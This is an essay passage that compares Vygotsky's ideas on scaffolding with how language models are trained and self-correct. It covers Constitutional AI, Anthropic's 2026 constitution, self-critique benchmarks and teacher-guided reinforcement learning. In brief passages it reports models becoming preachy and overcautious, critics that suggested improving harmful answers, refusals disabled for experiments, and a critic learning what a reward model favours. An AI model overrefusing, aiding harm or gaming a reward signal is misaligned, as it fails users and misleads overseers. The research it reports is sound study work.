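| Making the first model helpful | Text for pretraining and choices between answers | The answers to choose from |
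| Collecting harmful prompts | 42,496 prompts | 140,335 more, based on examples |
| Critique and revision | 16 principles and worked examples | Four critiques and four revisions per prompt |
| Fine-tuning | 135,296 ordinary requests | Revised answers and helpful answers |
| Preference labels | 16 principles for comparing answers, worked examples and 135,296 helpfulness judgments | 182,831 harmlessness judgments |
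| Testing | 18,409 comparisons between trained models | The answers that people compared |

Like good guidance for a child, this guidance included a standard. The principles served the same purpose as the finished truck that Leo's mother kept pointing to, although "harmful" is much vaguer than a purple square in the corner. The model had to apply the word using what it had learned about privacy and law in its earlier training. The exact list of principles seems not to have mattered much, because revisions drawn from more principles scored no better for harmlessness than those drawn from fewer.

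Good guidance also responds to the learner's own errors. When people trained the first model to be helpful, they did respond to its errors, but only by choosing between two of its answers. Tayal and colleagues point out that such training reduces a judgment to a single number. Someone may prefer an answer because it handles an unusual case, but the model is trained only on the preference, without the reason for it.

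During self-critique, nobody looked at the model's answer before asking the model what was wrong with it. The request implied that something was harmful even if the answer was fine, as if a parent asked a child "What did you do wrong?" after every correct puzzle piece. This may be one reason why so many critiques exaggerated.

The researchers did respond to errors in the procedure as a whole. They added worked examples after the model mixed up critiques and revisions. When too much reinforcement learning made models preachy, with lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in answers to harmful prompts, they rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This help followed failures, but it addressed the model's general behaviour rather than a particular answer.

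The amount of help didn't depend on how well the model was doing. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, but every prompt still went through three more rounds. Under the contingent shift rule, the model should have got less help after a good revision. This may not matter much, because contingent teaching made no difference in the Dutch replication.

The model was given a principle while it wrote critiques. During reinforcement learning it answered without one, and only the feedback model was given a principle. The finished assistant needed neither a principle nor a feedback model. This resembles fading, except that the help ended on a schedule rather than because the learner had improved.

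What the assistant learned also differed from what Vygotsky described, because it practised giving the corrected answers but not the criticism that would lead to them. A child who trained this way would see many corrected puzzles and never hear anyone ask "Does it match?" Tayal and colleagues describe later methods that keep the critique in the training data, so that the model can learn how comments lead to corrections. However, the model may also learn to follow comments that are wrong.

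The third premise is therefore false for Constitutional AI, because people chose between the model's answers, wrote its standard and repaired the procedure when it went wrong. A narrower version is true, since nobody more capable told the model what was harmful about a particular answer it had given. The original premise could also become true of later models, because a person who can't follow a model's proof is not a more capable partner for that model.

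### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic has changed the method a lot since Bai and colleagues' original paper. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its general-purpose Claude models, replacing a list of separate principles with a long document, written mainly for Claude, that explains the reasons behind its principles. Anthropic argues that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways in order to use good judgment in unfamiliar situations. It kept firm rules for a few very dangerous cases, such as serious help with a bioweapons attack.

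*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an unexplained rule could go wrong. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their emotions, even when this isn't in the person's interest, the model might learn more generally to protect itself at the expense of the person it is talking to. Askell and colleagues would like Claude to understand most situations well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself".

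This is close to the distinction Díaz and colleagues drew between obeying a command one has internalised and forming one's own plan. It also fits the finding that pupils who worked out their own maths instructions were best at transferring their gains to other tasks. But that was a small study of schoolchildren, and Askell and colleagues say their view of how rules generalise is their current understanding and may change.

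Models now also do more of the guiding. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later versions on both. Anthropic also asked earlier versions to comment on the constitution, which lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic still sets the standard, but an older Claude model can provide some of the feedback on a new one's behaviour. If the older model overlooks some kind of error, the new one may learn to overlook it too.

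Anthropic does not intend to withdraw human guidance completely for now. When values conflict, it wants Claude to generally put safety first, where safety means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct Claude. Askell and colleagues explain that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. A tutor who can't yet tell whether a pupil has understood has a similar reason to delay fading support.

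### Learning from other people's corrections

Even before it receives any human feedback, a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text in which people correct one another, such as forum posts that point out bugs or teachers' explanations of where a pupil's proof went wrong. If this counts as guidance, every language model has had some.

However, none of these corrections is a reply to the model. Suppose one person writes that 17 × 6 is 112 and another replies that it's 102. The model learns to predict the reply, and training adjusts it if it predicts badly, but the model didn't make the original mistake. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that the model is therefore trained to continue other people's text but later has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*,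 similarly object that training on fixed text overlooks interactive feedback, and train models with hints from a teacher instead.

Children can learn from help meant for someone else, as the Guatemalan Mayan children did when an adult taught their siblings to make a toy. Models seem to do something similar. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model spontaneously reflected on its work in about 0.6 per cent of cases on a set of maths problems. Its internal activity distinguished reflective from unreflective text much more often than this low rate would suggest. This looks a little like Flavell's production deficiency, in which children can use a helpful strategy but rarely think to do so.

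*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) adds that the habit grows during pretraining. The researchers gave partly trained models examples with deliberate errors. The models could already correct some of the errors, and they pointed errors out explicitly more often as pretraining went on. So a model can begin to criticise itself before anyone has given it feedback on an answer. This counts against the strictest version of the analogy, in which self-critique can't appear without earlier guidance. But the 0.6 per cent figure is very low, and the finding doesn't show that the criticism is any good.

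A model that learns many ways to say "there's a mistake in step three" from overheard corrections may still not learn when to say it. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) describes experiments in which a teacher model showed good replies to BabyLMs, small models whose training text is limited to roughly the amount of language a child meets. The paper suggests that demonstrations show a learner which forms to use, but that learning "when and why" to use them requires feedback adapted to the learner.

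### Proposals that start from Vygotsky

According to *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026), researchers increasingly apply scaffolding and the zone of proximal development to language models. Some also want to give AI systems the social stage that Vygotsky described.

In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) propose that a partner should first describe what an autotelic agent is doing, explain things and suggest plans. Autotelic agents are programs that choose their own goals, often in a simulated world. The agent would learn to use this language, and then to produce it, until it could describe its own behaviour "just like a caretaker would". One existing system, IMAGINE, combines parts of descriptions it has received into goals that nobody has given it.

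Colas and colleagues see language models as imperfect stores of human culture that such agents could consult, perhaps only when they get stuck. But they suspect that exposure to culture may not be enough to produce an agent that learns socially on its own. If they are right, pretraining can't replace the missing exchanges, however many conversations the training data includes.

An experiment at DeepMind suggests that a system needs little language from people before it can usefully describe things to itself. Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, had people write captions for 78,000 images from a virtual playhouse and trained a system to caption images. To test it on something new, they removed every caption that involved a drum, then added some drum captions back. With as few as 150 of these, an agent that learned from the system's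 captions could pick up a drum and deliver it, although it had never practised a task with one. The result may not extend to self-critique, because finding a flaw in one's own reasoning is much harder than naming a drum.

The describer can also be a model. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), a model that handles both images and text describes an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to generate a compressed version of those descriptions for itself. The researchers base this on Vygotsky's concept of internalization.

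Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask how an agent learns to be a good critic. Telling a model to play the critic does not make it rigorous, and they predict that a model which has learned from partners who always agree will be just as uncritical of itself. They would rather train it with partners who misunderstand, object and ask for clarification. Since people in conversation stop to sort out a misunderstanding about every 84 seconds, they suggest starting with records of such moments.

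As evidence, they cite a study in which models trained on resolving disagreements reasoned up to 29 per cent better than models working alone. They admit that the dialogue itself may not be responsible for the gain, because models often do better just by generating more text before they answer. They propose comparing a model trained on solitary reasoning with one trained on records of disputes. A fair comparison would give both models the same amount of text and computation.

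### Wallis's view that models still need teaching

In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Wallis (2026) argues that language models lack something more basic than a good critic, namely the ability to think with symbols that stand for things. Wallis thinks they do what Vygotsky's circle called primitive thinking, in which one familiar activity calls up the next without such symbols. Thinking with symbols is a cultural skill that adults pass on to children, and Wallis holds that models still need someone to teach it to them.

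The paper illustrates this with a toddler called Amara, who wakes up and says something like "duck". Her grandfather assumes that she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. She may not have meant that, but she learns that the sound leads to a trip to the pond, and later that it refers to the birds. As in Vygotsky's example of pointing, an adult treats the child's action as meaningful before it is. Wallis thinks a language model that plays chess is still at the earlier stage. It continues a written sequence of moves the way people usually do, without thinking about the pieces.

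Wallis (2026) adds in a later paper, *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, that models absorb much "cultural intelligence" from their training text, and that some failures may come from missing cognitive tools. Models could once add two and three but not three and 21,412,717. In Wallis's account, they lacked the practice of building large sums out of small ones, which children learn at school. Wallis suggests finding other missing tools by closely studying how people solve problems together.

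Models now do far harder mathematics than this. Either their training has supplied the missing tools, or completing familiar sequences can achieve more than Wallis expects. The theory is hard to test because it can explain a success as good completion and a failure as a missing tool. To make it testable, Wallis would have to name in advance a task that completion could not solve.

Colas and Wallis would both accept something like the third premise, but they disagree about what is missing. Colas and colleagues point to exchanges with others that an agent can turn into its own speech. Wallis points to the ability to think with symbols, which a model could still lack after receiving any number of comments on its answers.

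### A learner that starts with adult language

One objection to the analogy is that a language model is nothing like a preschooler. Yan and colleagues contrast the billions or trillions of tokens in a model's training text with the much smaller amount of language that reaches a child, along with abundant sights and sounds. A three-year-old is learning to talk and to control herself at the same time, whereas a model has been trained on many versions of "check your work" before anyone asks it to check anything.

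This weakens the second premise as applied to models. Adults give children, among other things, words for directing themselves, and a model already has those. Meichenbaum had to teach impulsive children to ask "Did I check them all?", whereas a pretrained model will readily continue a text in which someone asks that question.

But a model may have the words for a criticism without understanding what they are for. The husband who reported the faulty carburettor could take the words to a mechanic, while a model that criticises itself has to interpret the criticism and fix the problem on its own.

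A child also gets some corrections that don't depend on language, as when a puzzle piece won't go in. A model that works only with text has no equivalent, because nothing physically stops it from writing a false sentence. To find the error, it must either have learned the right standard from people or their writing, or use a verifier, such as a proof checker, that tests the answer independently.

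## What self-critique misses without an independent source of correction

Suppose someone asks a language model for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 60 kilometres an hour and returns by the same road at 40. The answer is 48, because the car spends longer on the slower journey, but a model that has learned to average the two speeds will answer 50. If asked to check, it may add 60 and 40, divide by two and get 50 again. A calculator wouldn't expose the error, because the arithmetic is correct. A short program that divided the total distance by the total time would, because it wouldn't use the model's faulty rule.

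### How an author can fail as a critic

The car problem is a case of missing knowledge. The model is like the two-year-old who thinks a puzzle is finished when all the holes are full, and looking again won't help either of them. Missing knowledge may also explain a finding in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026). The most accurate model, from DeepSeek, got 94 per cent of the questions right but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its errors, while GPT-3.5, a weaker model, corrected 26.8 per cent. A strong model already gets the easier questions right, so its remaining errors are more likely to come from gaps in its knowledge. The comparison is rough because the DeepSeek model made few errors.

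Models also miss errors that they know enough to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct errors in their own output and the same errors when they seem to come from someone else. The shortfall, or "blind spot", was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5 per cent for 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced this by 89.3 per cent, to about 7 per cent. Since "Wait" adds no mathematical knowledge, the models must already have had much of what they needed.

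But the blind-spot rate covers only answers that contain an error, so a model that reconsidered everything could score well and still change many right answers to wrong ones. A critic biased towards finding faults may report one that isn't there, or look for a real one in the wrong place. When the models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* used their own hints about where an error was, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8 to 15.5 per cent and Claude's from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent.

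### When checking does more harm than good

Whether self-critique raises accuracy depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it spoils:

net change = (1 − a)·d·r − a·f·b

Here a is the share of first answers that are right. The critic detects a share d of the errors, and the model corrects a share r of those. The critic also wrongly flags a share f of the right answers, and the model changes a share b of those to wrong answers.

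Suppose a is .80, d is .5, and r and b are both .6. The table shows what happens to 1,000 questions at two false-alarm rates.

| | f = .10 | f = .15 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 200 | 200 |
| Errors detected | 100 | 100 |
| Errors repaired | 60 | 60 |
| Right first answers | 800 | 800 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Right answers spoiled | 48 | 72 |
| Net change | +12 | −12 |
| Final accuracy | 81.2% | 78.8% |

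Five more false alarms per hundred right answers turn a small gain into an equally small loss. The break-even rate is 12.5 per cent.

The same critic does more damage to a more accurate model, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. If the model had started at 95 per cent accuracy, the critic with the lower rate of false alarms would have repaired 15 answers and spoiled 57, lowering accuracy by 4.2 points. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that, at this starting accuracy, spoiling more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if the critic repairs every error.

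Reitich's version of the formula uses only two rates, the share of wrong answers that become right and the share of right answers that become wrong. It is always exact, whereas the longer version assumes that a model changes only what it has flagged. Real models don't always do this. The Claude model that corrected 29.1 per cent of its errors detected only 10.1 per cent of them when asked to look for errors.

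Early research on self-correction often reported only the net change. In the best-known example, from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school maths problems right, but only 183 after reviewing its own work. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, Reitich calculates that the review spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers. When the researchers used the answer key to protect right answers from revision, the score rose to 195, so GPT-4 could repair some errors when it didn't have to judge which answers to leave alone. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) then surveyed the field and separated tests in which a model receives reliable feedback from tests in which it has to find its own mistakes, which researchers had often grouped together as self-correction.

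### How newer models check their own work

Models newer than GPT-4 can also make their answers worse by reconsidering them. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 models to reconsider their answers without giving them any new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the reading questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones.

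The largest gain in maths was for a small Llama model, which rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K. It corrected 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 19.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started at 80 per cent would have lost about 8 points. The 17.4 per cent is suspiciously low. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.6 per cent for the same model on the same kind of problem. Zhang's set-up may have given the model little room for working on its first attempt, in which case much of the gain came from having a second attempt.

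Tie and colleagues built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare 11 correction methods. One of them, Reflexion, asks a model to reflect on what went wrong and try again. They tested Reflexion with and without outside tools such as web search, and averaged the results over several models.

| Test | No correction | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (HotpotQA) | 80.8% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
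| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 75.1% | 65.0% | 81.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.6% | 19.3% | 26.9% |

This evidence for outside correction may be weaker than it looks because, as Tie and colleagues note, Reflexion was designed to use tools. Self-Refine, a method that uses no tools, raised scores to 81.8 per cent on competition maths and 40.7 per cent on graduate-level science. The science questions come from GPQA, which normally gives four choices per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. If the models began below that level, part of the science gain may come from giving answers in the right form.

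For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers also counted how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, in which a model asks itself questions about its draft, Claude corrected 31.6 per cent of its wrong answers in graduate-level science but changed 8.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Only about a third of its first answers were right, so these rates imply an accuracy gain of about 19 percentage points. In general knowledge, it corrected 52.1 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 6.7 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. But 88 per cent of its first answers there were right, so the corrections and new errors almost cancel out.

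A method that looked up evidence on the web corrected about the same share of Claude's general-knowledge errors, 51.3 per cent, but made only 4.5 per cent of its right answers wrong. That would raise accuracy by about 2 points. In this case, outside evidence helped mainly by keeping Claude from changing right answers.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Tie and colleagues found that extra rounds of correction did little for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often check it as they go. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how this checking works by planting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's working and letting the model continue.

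Three models based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer to 55 to 78 per cent of school maths problems even though their working still contained an error. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent of cases. Phan and colleagues call this a hidden ability to critique. The same pattern appeared on newly written problems, so the models weren't simply remembering the answers.

The models did much worse with their own errors than with planted ones. By the researchers' figures, when the models' own working on ordinary school maths problems led to a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only about 7 to 11 per cent of the time. A planted error is often one the model would have avoided, which makes it easier to correct than the errors the model tends to make itself.

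In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also planted errors in models' reasoning. The full R1 model still got 89.3 per cent of school maths problems right, compared with 96.4 per cent without planted errors, while the small model Command R7B fell from 88.0 to 10.8 per cent. These results count against the view that models can't correct themselves at all, but Silver and colleagues warn that planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

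Phan and colleagues also showed that the hidden ability affects the answer. They compared a model's internal activity when it recovered from a planted error with its activity when there was no error to recover from, and took the average difference as a "critique vector". Adding the vector to the activity of Qwen3-4B, a small model, raised its accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to just over 50 per cent.

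A stronger critical signal sometimes made models find faults in correct working, and it helped less with ordinary problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the largest model's score rose from 63.3 to 66.7 per cent, a gain of one problem. Phan and colleagues suggest that models fail on problems this hard because they lack knowledge, not because they forget to check.

### Training a critic with an answer key

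A model can become a better critic without learning from a stronger one. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of the same model and trained one to answer maths questions and the other to criticise the answers. In the first stage, the critic earned a reward when its verdict on an answer agreed with the answer key. In the second, it also earned one when its advice led to a correct revision.

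The first stage turned out to be important because a critic has to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones before its advice is much use. When Xi and colleagues rewarded critics only for the results of their advice, some became too cautious and left errors alone, while others became too aggressive and spoiled right answers. In terms of the formula, the cautious critics lowered both d and f, and the aggressive ones raised both.

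On the MATH competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters got 45.7 per cent right alone. It got 51.8 per cent with a critic that had only learned from examples of critiques, and 58.4 per cent with the fully trained critic, whose verdicts were correct 85.2 per cent of the time. Training the first model directly on the right answers, with no critic, raised its score to only 49.8 per cent, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. On multiple-choice algebra, the gain was much smaller, at 2.4 points. The researchers

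report the best results from each training run, which may overstate the method's benefit.

The critic had no answer key during the tests, but it had learned from one. Critique-RL is therefore good evidence that a critic doesn't need a more capable teacher, but not that it can do without an independent standard. Calling this self-improvement can hide how much of the improvement came from outside the model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to allow teachers, verifiers and separate critics, provided that people don't have to keep correcting the model.

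Xi and colleagues also tried the method on news summaries, which have no single right answer, so they replaced the answer key with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. The revised summaries averaged 20.81 with a trained critic, compared with 19.94 with an untrained critic and 19.69 for the first drafts. But they used the same reward model to train the critic and to score the results, so the gain shows that the critic learned what the reward model scores highly, and readers might judge the summaries differently.

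### Values have no answer key

Self-critique about values has the same problem. Someone has to decide which answers are harmful before anyone can count how many the critic missed, and people disagree about that. Some mistakes also matter more than others. If a critic blocks one set of working instructions for a weapon and makes the model refuse one harmless question about fireworks, the two changes don't cancel out.

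In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters instead of the original 52 billion. Harmful requests succeeded 71 per cent of the time before this training and 42 per cent after it. But the model's average score in ordinary conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because of worse replies to follow-up questions.

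The trained model also showed signs of collapse, in which a model deteriorates after training on model-written text. It sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions. The critic checked for harm, and the emojis were harmless, so they ended up in the training data. Zhang suggests having a more advanced model clean up the revisions, though a simple filter for repeated emojis would have caught this particular fault.

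Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful prompts. They first disabled the models' refusals so that any improvement would come from the critique. The two models based on Llama improved most. The other two, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

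The models that failed still did fairly well on a multiple-choice safety test. Qwen2.5 could pick out harmful situations from a list, but when someone described a situation and asked whether it was wrong, it almost always answered no. It apparently failed to use this knowledge when writing critiques. Disabling its refusals may have caused this, since its score on a test of everyday morality fell by 20 points afterward.

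We can't learn much about frontier models from either study. Zhang thinks larger models avoid collapse, but tested only one size. Zhang also used a much stronger model, GPT-4o, to choose between answers in the last stage of training, so the improvement in safety didn't come from self-critique alone. Chacón Menke and Phan never trained their models on the critiques, and they tested models they had deliberately altered. A frontier model would probably detect much of the harm that Gemma-2 missed. It could still miss harm that its training had taught it to treat as normal, and a study of small models can't show how often that happens.

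### Whether the checker has to be more capable

If a self-critical model needs an outside source of correction, that source does not have to be more capable than the model, although Vygotsky's account suggests it should be. Mathematics provides a clear example. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

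Lean is far less capable than Claude in almost every way. It couldn't have found the proof or suggested an idea for it. It only checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but it does this very reliably, and the rules don't change if Claude has misunderstood something. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier to prove.

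A perfect checker detects every error and raises no false alarms, so d is 1, f is 0 and the formula reduces to (1 − a)·r. If a is .80 and r is .6, accuracy would rise by 12 points, compared with 1.2 points for the self-critic in the earlier example.

A good but imperfect critic can also help a more capable model. When Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critic with a model ten times its size, the larger model's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent, a gain of only about six problems.

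An independent source of correction can still do harm if it makes too many mistakes. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to another model, which then solved the same 500 arithmetic problems again. Llama 3.2 got 83.8 per cent right by itself, but only 67.4 per cent after it saw the solutions of a Mistral model that had scored 34.6 per cent. Llama's solutions raised Mistral's score to 85.2 per cent. Azmitia's five-year-olds also gained little from building with another beginner.

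Independence matters most when two critics have to agree. The critic in the earlier example detects half of all errors and flags 10 per cent of right answers. Adding a second critic that makes exactly the same mistakes leaves the gain at 1.2 points. If the second critic is equally good but its mistakes are independent, and the model revises only when both object, they detect 25 per cent of errors but flag only 1 per cent of right answers, and the gain rises to 2.5 points. If the model instead revises whenever either one objects, the false alarms add up and accuracy falls slightly.

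A checker needs to be reliable on the question at hand, and its mistakes should differ from the author's. General capability helps if it makes a checker more reliable, but a very capable checker that shares the author's blind spots may add less than a simple program.

Values have no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker. Some questions have checkable answers, such as whether a reply contains someone's home address or whether a model deleted a file it had promised to keep. People can judge the rest, and their values don't come from the model, but they are slow, they disagree, and a persuasive answer can mislead them. A reward model is faster, but it can only imitate the judgments it was trained on. A model from another developer might have different blind spots, though developers train on much of the same text. An earlier version of the same model is the least independent of these options.

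The two-critic example suggests combining several of these and examining the cases where they disagree. This would still miss mistakes they share, and when the mistakes concern values, it is hard to know how many there are.

### Correct feedback that doesn't help

Even with a perfect checker, r still depends on the model, which has to make the repair. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, another model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

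Accuracy rose quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. On hard competition maths, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 per cent short. Of the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts, 62.8 to 100 per cent, depending on the version and the test, remained because the model hadn't acted on clear and accurate feedback. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the topic explained this. Making models avoid their earlier wrong answers helped, but didn't solve the problem.

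The feedback still came from a model, which sometimes explained things badly. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using tasks that a simple program could check completely, such as writing a text of an exact length that includes certain words. After each draft, the program listed everything that was still wrong, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix it.

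The 19 models' success rates ranged from 17.4 to 99.8 per cent. Size explained only part of the difference, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time and a Qwen model four times as large only 56.0 per cent. The Llama model also did better than its rivals when they started from the same draft. When models failed, they had often gone back to a draft they had already tried. One of them typically left the word count unchanged, even when the program's instruction was to add twenty words.

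The best models rarely had this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0 per cent, so it isn't common to all language models. However, these tasks were easy to understand, whereas the models in *Feedback Friction* had to work out harder mathematics from an explanation. Feedback about values is often vaguer still. A model can follow "delete four words" exactly, but if it is told to "be less condescending", it has to work out which words were the problem.

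## What a stronger teacher adds when its help is later withdrawn

Researchers can find out what guidance adds by training two copies of the same model, giving only one help from a more capable model during training, and then testing both without help. Several teams have run similar experiments, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer.

### Why a model learns nothing from problems it always fails

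In these experiments, the student model attempts each problem several times and a verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In a common version called GRPO, the size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage", which is its score minus the average score of all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those scores.

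Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts at a problem right. The average score is .25 and the standard deviation is about .43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

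| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

A hint that raises the success rate from 1 to 50 per cent therefore makes the model about thirteen times as likely to learn anything from a problem. This reason for fitting help to the learner doesn't apply to children in the same way, because a child can often see why an attempt failed, while the model receives only a score of zero.

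Easier problems are not always a substitute for hints. *POPE* (2026) describes an experiment in which guidance on 256 hard problems helped a model solve more of them, but practice on 256 easy problems did not.

### AutoScaffold's teacher

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Its teacher is GPT-5.5, whose parameters don't change. Every ten training steps, the teacher examines the student's recent work and revises the hints in the student's prompts.

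The teacher can look up success rates with and without hints, read individual attempts, compare all the attempts at one task, and review its last three decisions. It may see the answers to training tasks, but never the tasks in the final test. It writes general strategies for a type of task and, in maths, decides how much of a worked solution to reveal for each problem.

One test is a household game in which the student types commands such as "heat mug 1 with microwave 1". Thirty steps into one run, the student could complete only 6.2 per cent of the heating tasks by itself. The teacher read four failed attempts and found 38 actions involving the coffee machine or the stove but none involving the microwave, the only appliance that works. It rewrote the hint to direct the student to the microwave. For tasks with two objects, it proposed a procedure for placing them one at a time.

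The system then tried each new hint on 30 games kept out of training. The student won 40 per cent of the heating games with the new hint, 30 per cent with the old one and 6.7 per cent with none, so the teacher adopted the new hint. It dropped the two-object procedure because the student won 10 per cent of games with it and 13.3 per cent without. These are differences of three games and one game, so either could easily be due to chance. Over a whole run, though, the testing was valuable. When the teacher used untested hints, the student's final success rate was 79.8 per cent, lower than the 86.7 per cent for training with no teacher at all.

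The student received a general strategy on at most half of its tasks so that it also practised without one. Giving it the strategy every time reduced its final success rate from 93.9 to 86.0 per cent. As a form of fading, the teacher was instructed to begin withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeded more than half the time without it. In the run described above, the heating hint disappeared four updates later.

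All the scores below are from tests without hints.

| Task | Student | Trained without hints | Trained with AutoScaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household game | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Questions needing a search tool | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Maths, six tests | Qwen3-4B | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Competition maths, five tests | Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4% | 62.4% |

The scores for training without hints come from earlier papers, so other differences between the teams' training runs could explain part of the gains. For a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues copied the same student at several points in its training on the household game. They trained the copies for another 20 steps with the revised hints, the old hints or no hints, and the revised hints produced the best results every time. Adjusting help to the learner therefore made a difference here, although the contingent shift rule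 made no difference for the three-year-olds in the Dutch replication.

The teacher may not have needed to be more capable than the student. On the six maths tests, a method called SAGE, in which the student writes its own hints, scored 70.0 per cent, practically the same as AutoScaffold's 70.1. The student didn't work entirely without outside guidance, though, because people had designed SAGE's levels of hint and its rules for choosing between them. There is no such comparison for the household game, where the teacher helped most.

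### Holding success near 50 per cent

AutoScaffold's teacher judges for itself how much help to give. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, use a formula instead. They show that the most a model can gain from one training step on a problem is roughly

a(1 − a) / 2β

where a is the model's success rate on the problem and β is the strength of the penalty for changing too much at once. The limit is highest at a = .5, where a(1 − a) is .25, compared with .09 at a = .1. This is only an upper limit, so a problem with a 50 per cent success rate could still teach the model little.

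The SEELE method gives the student a hint, consisting of the opening steps of a solution written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. The student makes 32 attempts at each problem in four rounds of eight. After each round, SEELE fits an S-shaped curve of success against hint length and chooses the length that should give 50 per cent success in the next round. The curve comes from item response theory, which test designers use to predict whether a person of a given ability will answer a question correctly.

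Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 24.2 per cent accuracy on six maths tests after ordinary GRPO and 34.2 per cent after SEELE. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model that already specialised in maths, averaged 55.7 per cent after GRPO and 59.0 per cent after SEELE.

Most of the smaller model's gain did not depend on tailoring the hints to it. It scored 24.0 per cent with the shortest fixed hints and between 31.5 and 31.7 with three longer fixed lengths. With hints of random length, which resemble the "swing" teaching of the 1978 pyramid experiment, it scored 32.1 per cent. So about eight of the ten points came from getting hints at all, and about two from getting the right amount. Two points is a believable benefit from contingent help, unlike the very large differences reported in 1978.

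SEELE also trains the student a little to imitate the hints, which could have contributed to the gain. However, training the student only to imitate DeepSeek's solutions gave 25.8 per cent, so imitation alone doesn't explain much of the gain.

### Help that the student can't copy

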